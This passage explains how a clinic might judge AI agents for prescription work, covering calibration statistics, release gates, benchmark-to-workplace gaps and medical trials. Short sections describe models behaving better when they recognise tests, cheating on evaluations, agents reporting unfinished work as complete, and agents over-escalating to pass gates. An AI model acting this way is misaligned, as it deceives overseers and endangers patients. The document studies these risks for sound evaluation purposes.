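### Why several cut-offs need a correction

The 0.3% bound is valid only because the clinic chose its cut-off before it saw the errors. Trying 20 cut-offs and keeping the one with the best result would be like the supplier testing 14 versions and reporting one. A cut-off with an unacceptable error rate has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the 20 tests were independent and every cut-off were only just unacceptable, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The real chance is lower because the cut-offs share many of the same cases, but it can still be well above 5%.

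The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs. Each of the 20 cut-offs is then tested at the 0.25% level, which raises the upper bound for two errors in 2,000 from 0.3% to 0.5%.

A statistical method called Learn then Test turns this into a general procedure. The clinic first sets the highest error rate it will accept, say 0.5%. For each cut-off, it calculates the probability of seeing as few errors as it observed if the true error rate were at that limit. It accepts a cut-off only if this probability is low enough, after a correction that keeps the chance of accepting any cut-off with a true error rate above the limit to at most 5%.

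Bonferroni is one such correction. Another is to test the cut-offs in an order fixed in advance, usually from the strictest to the loosest, and stop at the first one that fails. Each test can then use the full 5%. For the clinic to accept any unacceptable cut-off, the first unacceptable one in the sequence would have to pass, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The clinic's calibration cases might give these results:

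| Confidence cut-off | Requests above it | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 0.5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 800 | 0 | 1.8% | Accept |
| 97 | 1,400 | 1 | 0.7% | Accept |
| 95 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.3% | Accept |
| 90 | 2,300 | 9 | 29% | Stop |

The clinic can use the cut-off of 95 with no penalty for having tried the others, but the order in which it tries them matters. If it had started with a cut-off so strict that only 300 requests were above it, even a perfect result would have had a 22% chance of being luck, and the procedure would have ended there.

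Conformal risk control is a related method that limits the average risk. It counts an error only when the agent acts alone and is wrong, so raising the cut-off can never increase the count. With n calibration cases and e such errors, the clinic picks the lowest cut-off for which

(e + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next request as an error. With 2,500 cases and a limit of 0.1%, the formula allows one error. The clinic would therefore choose 97 from the four cut-offs in the table, because the two errors at 95 give 3/2,501, or 0.12%.

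This guarantee holds only on average over the sets of calibration cases that the clinic might have drawn, so a clinic whose set happens to contain unusually few agent errors could exceed its error limit. Learn then Test controls how often that happens. The 0.1% is also a share of all requests, including those that go to a doctor, so an agent that escalates nearly everything can meet the limit even if it is often wrong when it acts.

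Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, and in the same way. A clinic that calibrates on its own patients and then takes over a nursing home can no longer rely on this assumption, and the mix of cases can also change in much less obvious ways. Even when the assumption holds, neither method limits the error rate for each group of patients separately. The agent could be confidently wrong about people with changed kidney function while its overall error rate stayed within the limit.

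### Release gates for safety rules

Some rules are too important to judge by an average success rate. Song proposes releasing a new version of an agent only if it meets a pass^k threshold on every safety rule and every rule about when to abstain. The tester runs each test case three to five times, and the threshold is 100%, so one violation in any run blocks the release. For ordinary quality rules, Song suggests a threshold such as 95%.

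Song uses an invented example to show why the gates are separate. A team edits the instructions of an agent that approves product reviews, and its overall pass^5 rises from 91% to 93.5%. But the new version also publishes personal data in three of 20 test cases that contain it. The overall score alone would justify the release, but the safety gate blocks it. Song also tracks unnecessary escalations, because an agent could otherwise pass every safety gate by handing over all its work.

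However, a perfect result on so few runs is weak evidence of a low violation rate. If an agent succeeds in all 100 runs (20 cases with five runs each), the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 3% when the runs are independent and 14% when the agent always does the same thing on the same case. An agent that broke the rule in 1% of runs, independently each time, would have a 37% chance of passing all 100 runs.

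The gate is good at catching a version that has become much worse, such as the one in Song's example, but it can't show that a version meets the clinic's limit of one dangerous dose in 100,000 renewals.

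## Why success falls on messy, loosely specified work

The calibration cases and release gates in the last section depend on somebody knowing the right answer in advance, but for much of the clinic's work nobody does. In a test of the discharge-letter job, the agent would get a legible letter, a complete list of the patient's prescriptions and an instruction to report every difference. In the clinic, the letter may be missing a page, the prescription list may be out of date, and the doctor may have asked only to "sort this one out". Work is messy when it has unclear goals, missing context, changing conditions or no quick signal of success. Agents do worse at messy work than their benchmark scores suggest, though how much worse varies widely.

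### How the job differs from the test

A test task normally contains everything needed to solve it, because its designers would otherwise reject it as unfair. A real letter to a clinic may say "restart usual tablets" when only the patient's daughter knows which tablets those are. The patient's regular doctor would know to phone her. Someone new to the patient would first have to realize that they needed to ask, and an agent is always in that position unless the clinic has written the background down.

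The goal is also often unclear. The test requires a list of differences, but the doctor wants the patient to end up on the right drugs. A complete list of 40 differences could pass the test and still make the one that matters hard to find. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the company that makes the coding agent Devin, similarly reports that models working on software struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change.

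Other people may also change the information while the agent is working. A pharmacist may correct the record after the agent has read it, or the hospital may send a second letter that contradicts the first. Most test files don't change during the test.

A programmer can run a program and see within seconds that it crashes. If the agent leaves a patient on two blood pressure drugs instead of one, the first sign may be a fall three weeks later, and nobody may link it to the drugs. Slow feedback also makes a model harder to train. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, have been driven by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method is harder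 to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The clinic is therefore likely to be slowest to notice mistakes in the kind of work that agents have practised least.

Some steps in real work are irreversible. A clinic can't undo a prescription once the pharmacy has handed over the tablets. In a test, an agent can retry after a failure, and the tester restores the database afterwards.

Finally, an automatic check may miss part of what makes the work good. A program can compare drug names and doses with an answer key, but it can't easily determine whether the next doctor will understand why the agent stopped a drug.

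### METR's messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such differences matter. They listed 16 properties that make a task messier, such as limited resources, an environment that changes by itself, irreversible mistakes, and the need to coordinate with others in real time or seek out information. They gave each of the longer tasks in their suite one point for every property it had, predicted the success rate on each task from its length, and compared the prediction with the actual result.

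Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. Each extra point on a 16-point messiness scale was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone predicted. The average task scored about 3, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the suite had no tasks in the range where much professional work may fall.

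If the clinic's discharge letters scored 8 and its test cases scored 3, we would expect the success rate on the letters to be 40 percentage points lower. This calculation shows only that the effect can be large. It gives every factor the same weight, although an irreversible mistake surely matters more to a clinic than a limited budget. The scores also depend on people's judgement, and messy tasks may be harder for reasons that the list leaves out.

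Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at about the same pace on messier tasks as on tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. A clinic deciding what to let an agent do today still needs to know its current success rate, because an agent that is improving quickly may succeed only 20% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues also read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and 32 by o1, a model OpenAI released about a year later. The older model failed 12 times by repeating an action that had already failed, while the newer one did so only twice. Failures from giving up too early rose from eight to 16. The newer model solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Agents still seemed to struggle where they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. Giving up early is relatively safe if the agent says so and a doctor takes over,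 but the clinic may not find out if the agent reports an unfinished comparison as complete.

### When a person judges the result

Software is convenient for studying quality that automatic checks miss, because researchers can score the same work twice. They first run the automatic tests, then ask the project's maintainers whether they would accept the code.

In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its work was good enough for the projects to use without changes. Even code that worked correctly lacked adequate tests or documentation, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. METR estimated that fixing a run that passed would take a person about 26 minutes, around a third of the time an experienced developer needed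 for the whole task.

So the agent could save a developer time and still be unfit to work alone. However, 18 tasks is a very small sample, and by the formula in the section on trials, zero out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

A larger METR study in March 2026 looked at work by agents from between mid-2024 and late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that the agents had written. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR treated that 68% as the ceiling, so an approval rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

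Human scoring is imperfect too. Experienced maintainers approved only 68% of the work that their own projects had accepted, so one doctor's verdict on a discharge letter can't serve as a perfect answer key. METR also points out that the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor normally would. This makes the comparison unfair as a measure of what the agents can do, but reasonable for setting an autonomy limit, because an agent that acts without review gets no criticism before its work takes effect.

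*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition built the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for the first version, spending over 40 hours on each, and decided what would make a change acceptable in their own project. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing one would stop a change in review however good the rest of it was. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero, and every other solution gets a weighted score for correctness, test quality, style and staying within the task.

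Version 2.0 appeared in October 2026 with higher standards and larger tasks. On average, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in Anthropic's own comparison.

With a score of 49.1%, the share of solutions that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1%, and is probably higher because a solution can clear them all and still lose marks. If the solutions that passed averaged 80 marks out of 100, for instance, about 61% would have passed, and a maintainer would still refuse nearly four changes in ten.

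### Success rates inside OpenAI

Benchmarks like FrontierCode still consist of jobs that somebody selected and prepared. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the work its researchers hand to agents. The first two rows below give the estimated success rates without human intervention, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other two rows come from putting those rates into METR's logistic formula, using the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale.

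| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at which success would be 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at which success would be 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Success on the shorter band doubled in seven months, which is fast progress, but the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time barely changed. The agents improved most on the longest tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter lengths. The bottom row could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because two points are too few to determine a curve and the 80% length is far below both of them. Still, an organisation that needs high reliability may have gained much less from this year's progress than the doubled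 success rate suggests.

Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. Although both are technical jobs inside one company, a single autonomy limit for "research tasks" would make little sense for both.

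Such differences make the trend hard to interpret, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents did not improve. The Rundown AI likewise says that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised the real figures.

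An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent in each session had done what the researcher wanted, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. This is a sensible way to draw a chart, but it could overstate the agents' success rate if the excluded sessions failed more often than the rest. If a fifth of all sessions had unclear outcomes and all of them failed, a reported success rate of 46% would really be 37%.

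The September report also found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A reported success rate of 60% could therefore mean that the agent finished fewer than 30% of such tasks by itself. Only the unaided rate is relevant to an autonomy limit, so a clinic reading a supplier's case studies should ask which rate the supplier is reporting.

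### Naam's comparison

METR's chart of time horizons circulates widely online, often with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the lengths implied by that chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of agents. At 80% success, the benchmark-based lengths were roughly nine hours and six hours, which is 33 times the 16 minutes seen inside OpenAI and 41 times the nine minutes seen inside Google. (OpenAI's two October success rates, put through the logistic formula, give the same 16 minutes.)

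Naam estimated those longer figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining a model's results on many benchmarks. ECI scores are related to METR's horizons, so they can be used to estimate a horizon for any model with an ECI score, even one METR hasn't tested. This let Naam estimate horizons for the same models that the two companies were using.

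One objection is that the ECI may be the wrong index. Horizons grow exponentially with the index, so a modest error in a model's score becomes a large error in hours. The conversion also extends to task lengths where METR's own suite gives little guidance. But the conversion error would have to be very large to explain the whole 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

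A better objection is that researchers at OpenAI sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea doesn't work. Benchmark designers usually make sure that somebody can solve each task. Impossible requests lower the internal success rate without showing any weakness in the agent.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. If 20% of the tasks in both bands were impossible, the agents' October success rates on the possible ones would be 57.5% and 43.75%. The same formula then gives an 80% length of about 44 minutes instead of 16, and the ratio drops from 33 to about 12. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap, but they could explain all of it only if there were an implausible number of them.

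The clinic will also receive requests that no agent can complete. If a discharge letter doesn't name the drug, the agent can't make the comparison and should escalate, so an agent that guesses has failed. Tests that compare models' abilities can fairly leave such cases out, but a clinic that left them out of its own test would lose some of the cases in which it most needs to know what the agent does.

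Naam also considers whether Anthropic is simply far ahead of the other two companies. This matters for Naam's larger ratios of 133 and 177, which compare those companies' figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier as a whole. These ratios are a poor guide to the difference between test and practice because they partly measure differences between models. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they compare each company's figures with its own models.

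Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% length has grown far more slowly than the benchmark trend. The table above supports this at 80% but much less so at 50%, where the length grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is close to METR's pace. Much of the disagreement about whether performance on real work is falling behind the benchmarks may arise because people look at different success rates. Safety-critical work needs success rates above 80%.

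### Tests of judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

An evaluation can run without errors and look professional but still measure nothing useful. Models that are otherwise very strong have produced such evaluations, and no automatic test would catch the problem. METR (2026) concluded from tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on the model's strong results in speeding up the training of a small language model, along with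 information from Anthropic. It still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

Two tasks can't establish how good AI judgement is in general. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said much more work is needed for a fuller understanding. Philosophical arguments are also very different from prescriptions. The closest equivalent at the clinic may be deciding which of a patient's eight drugs to stop. A model can write a fluent, well-referenced answer to that question that an experienced doctor would consider useless.

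### Familiar tasks and recognised tests

A score can mislead when the test leaves out parts of the job, and even when the test resembles the job quite closely.

A developer could lengthen its model's measured time horizon by training on similar tasks. *HCAST*, which supplies most of the longer tasks in METR's original suite, comes with a public description of each task. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the suite's tasks were about 1.5 to 3.5 hours long, and that most of these were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning projects. The developer could generate similar practice material or buy it from a specialist firm. Solving four more of the 14 tasks would raise the success rate in that range by 29 percentage points.

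Benchmark results can overstate a model's general ability even when nobody cheats. Developers have commercial reasons to train models on cybersecurity and machine learning, and the models do get better at them, but the improvement doesn't necessarily extend to everything else that takes a person three hours. For the same reason, a renewal system that its supplier has trained on thousands of textbook cases may do very well on a test drawn from the same textbooks. The clinic can reduce the problem by testing on its own recent requests, which no supplier has seen, and keeping them private afterwards.

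A model may also detect that it is being tested from ordinary details, such as invented patient names, suspiciously complete records or a dilemma that looks designed. It may then behave differently, with or without anything we would call intention, because its training may have rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests.

The danger for the clinic is a model that behaves better in a test than in use, the reverse of sandbagging. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 0.1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 1% of the cases it thinks are real. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, the test will show a violation rate of about 0.2%, a fifth of the real one. Running more trials doesn't help, because the upper bound will converge on about 0.2% instead of 1%.

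Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model's test results are misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating, where a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in its measurements. A clinic usually can't read a model's reasoning or question its developer in this way, but it can replay real requests in the same record system and format the agent will work with, so that the test at least resembles real use.

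### Whether a fixed discount works

Success rates on real work do not always fall below test scores by the same amount, so the clinic cannot subtract a fixed amount from a supplier's 99% and compare the result with the success rate it requires.

Some comparisons make it look as though high standards consistently cut scores roughly in half. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2*, the company's September 2026 announcement of its own coding model, lists seven models' scores on several benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the models scored between 81.5% and 92.8%. On FrontierCode 1.1, which has a stricter quality standard, each model scored 41% to 50% lower, in relative terms, than on Terminal-Bench.

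The next version of FrontierCode would have disappointed that reader. Cognition published scores on both versions for several models, including these six:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
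| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 48% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |

A prediction based only on Claude Opus 5.5's result would have been about 42% for SWE-2, nearly twice its actual score. SWE-2 also fell from third of these six on the older version to last on the newer one. Terminal-Bench shows the same pattern. SWE-2 scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on version 2.1 (92.8% to 89.9%) but much lower on the harder version 4 (27.3% to 57.9%).

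These are only differences between one benchmark and another, by the same company's count in each table. The step from a benchmark to a workplace changes more things at once, so there is little reason to expect a steadier discount there. The size of the loss depends on the model, the kind of work and the standard of success, and a clinic considering a new agent for a new job would have to guess all three effects. (The next section looks at how test scores have carried over to patients.)

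A discount can be useful within one job if the clinic measures it on that job. Suppose the agent processes 1,000 discharge letters and a program that compares drug names and doses passes 950 of them. Doctors then read a random 200 of the 950 and find that 20 are unusable, perhaps because the agent missed a note in the text of the letter. About 90% of the passing letters are therefore usable, or about 85.5% of all the letters if none of the 50 failures was actually acceptable. The clinic could apply that 90% to the same agent's next batch of the same kind of letter, but it would have no grounds for applying it to audits of repeat prescribing or to next year's model.

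Measuring each job takes a lot of time. To show a 99% success rate on discharge letters, the agent would have to handle 299 of them without a fault, and at 15 minutes each, doctors would need about 75 hours to judge the results. The letters should be a random sample of what arrives, including those with missing pages and those that nobody could complete, and the doctors should judge whether they would have let each result take effect without review. If the clinic first removes letters that seem like unfair tests of the agent, the sample will be another tidy benchmark.

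## From test scores to patients: evidence from medicine

A clinic that can't spare 75 hours to judge its own letters may hope to use an estimate from elsewhere. Medicine is a good source because researchers have tested the same language models on written cases and then with patients and clinicians. In some of these studies, most of the model's apparent ability did not carry over to patients, while in others the model clearly improved care. The losses came from what patients told the system, the mix of cases, the workflow around the system, or the definition of success.

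### Good alone, poor with users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested three language models alone and then with members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The three agreed on the right response to each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

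The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups got help from a language model, and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios as if they had the symptoms.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
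| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People without a language model chose the right response about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

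The first loss came from the patient's input. When the models had the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average, but they did so in only 69% of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. (The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem because trained staff supplied the photographs.)

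The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations, but users included one in their final answer in about a third at most. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34% were correct. Users were not very good at identifying the correct ones, and 39% of the conditions they listed were correct.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that two users sent GPT-4o similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark, quiet room and the other, who had written that the headache "came on suddenly", to go to the emergency room.

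Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. They also replaced the human users with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

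This exposes a weakness in the last section's recommendation to test an agent on old requests. Replaying them works well if the agent answers a single message. But if the agent can ask a question, the patient's reply depends on what it asked, and no old record contains that reply. To test such an agent, the clinic needs real people to exchange messages with it.

The participants were playing a part, so the drop may be larger or smaller for people who are really ill. Patients would know their own symptoms better than someone reading a scenario, but they might also be frightened or in pain.

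### Newer models

Bean and colleagues ran their experiment between August and October 2024, so all three models are more than two years old. The models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when working alone, so more medical knowledge would not have helped them much, but asking better questions might have. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the patient-input problem the "preformulation gap" and points out that doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study that it cites, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

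*Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* suggests how much good questions can improve triage, the judgment of what kind of care a patient needs. From the main complaint alone, DeepSeek V3.2 correctly triaged 84.4% of 160 people with low back pain, and ChatGPT 5.1 correctly triaged 75.6%. With answers to a structured questionnaire, the figures rose to 90.6% and 93.1%.

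A true repeat of the experiment would have members of the public use newer models. Two trials come close. AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* reports that one trial, in China, enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 to compare a language model with ordinary internet search. The other trial will compare a standard chat window with one designed to draw out symptoms in a structured way. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists it as still recruiting.

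*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of a newer product, the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, but the test had no human users. The researchers took 60 written cases, varied each in 16 ways, and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it underestimated 52% of all emergencies. For instance, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours for a dangerous complication of diabetes. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms.

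Most of the errors were in emergencies and in complaints that needed no urgent care. A test made up mainly of cases between these extremes would therefore have given a much better average, so the problem here was the mix of cases.

OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect typical use, because people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context (reported in Advisory Board, 2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of the test with 17 new scenarios, compared the exam-style format with ordinary patient messages, and concluded that the format itself affects the measured failures. The 52% may therefore overstate failures in everyday use. But a follow-up conversation only helps if it brings out the missing facts, and with the 2024 models it often didn't.

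### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Results have been better where the model advises a clinician instead of the patient directly. Penda Health runs a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the notes as the clinician types them, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice. A red pop-up warns of a possible safety problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

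*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half its clinicians. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the published figures, about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57% without it, and about 29% had a diagnostic error, compared with 35%.

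The result is favourable and comes from real patient care, but OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and the doctors agreed only moderately on what counted as an error.

Initially, the workflow limited how much the tool helped. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily have been chance. Clinicians with the tool left about as many red warnings unresolved as their colleagues, whose warnings the software recorded but did not show. Replies were slow, and some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. That month, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool produced several red warnings, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

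Penda made the software faster and coached its staff, and the share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. The underlying model was the same throughout, so no benchmark score could have distinguished the disappointing first month from the successful weeks that followed. (The margins of error for the two periods do overlap, so part of the improvement may be luck.)

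### Better decisions, similar outcomes

Fewer errors on paper should mean healthier patients, but this is much harder to show. In the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said in a follow-up call about a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered the call.

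Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of outcomes at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients in the first group and 24 in the second. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The tool may therefore have prevented some failures or made no difference.

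The quality of care did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times higher. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led to the discovery of an infant's heart defect, and that without it "that child would have just gone home." Such cases are far too rare to change a failure rate of 2%.

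This trial's weakness was its measure of success, treatment failure, which was too rare to reveal a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in even rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. Easier measures can mislead. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because the first group had got the medicine they came for. A clinic that judged its agent by how many patients went elsewhere could therefore reward inappropriate prescriptions.

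Neither study shows that the tool could act alone. Before the rollout, Penda audited 100 outputs from an earlier version and found none unsafe among the 99 it could rate. By the formula for tests with no failures, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 3%. When experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the later trial, they judged 11 to be unsafe and inappropriate and another 31 somewhat so. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because red warnings come from visits with more problems. But 42 doubtful warnings in 1,000 are acceptable only if someone can decline to follow them. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases.

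### A sepsis alarm that did not travel

In an older example, a score fell because two organisations defined success differently. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, supplied many American hospitals with a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so chance does not explain the fall in the model's score.

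In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on adults admitted to their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model gave a stay with sepsis a higher risk score than a stay without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers later explained that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Differences between hospitals' patients may also have contributed to the different results, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two causes. The renewal clinic could have the same problem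 if its supplier counted a renewal as correct whenever a doctor had once signed a similar one.

### A benchmark that scores harm

Most medical benchmarks give every wrong answer the same weight. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built one that measures how much harm the advice could do, and they have since updated it with newer models. Its 100 core cases come from questions that family doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect the patients. For each case, at least three doctors rated a long list of possible actions on a nine-point scale. A low rating means the action would harm the patient, and a high rating means omitting it would. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating.

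Language models now do so well on tests of medical knowledge that those tests barely distinguish between them. On NOHARM, the share of cases in which a system's advice could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The best results came from specialised clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering.

A system can easily have a high average score and a worrying number of bad cases, because each case involves many decisions. NOHARM has about 42 rated actions per case. If a system handled each action correctly 99.5% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would make at least one mistake in about 19% of cases. Most of those mistakes would be minor, but the average doesn't show which ones are serious.

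Even 2.9% is high for a system that acts alone. At the clinic's earlier figure of $20,000 per failure, it comes to $580 of expected harm per case, while a review costs $20. The real figure is probably lower, because NOHARM assumes that someone carries out the advice as if it were complete, and its automatic grader often counts a step as missing when the answer only implies it. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. Doing nothing may be the relevant comparison for a patient who can't see a specialist for months.

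The case mix is more realistic than in most benchmarks, but doctors had already turned each patient's story into a clear question, and the team added details where a case was hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues also made ten versions of every case with changes that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on these versions.

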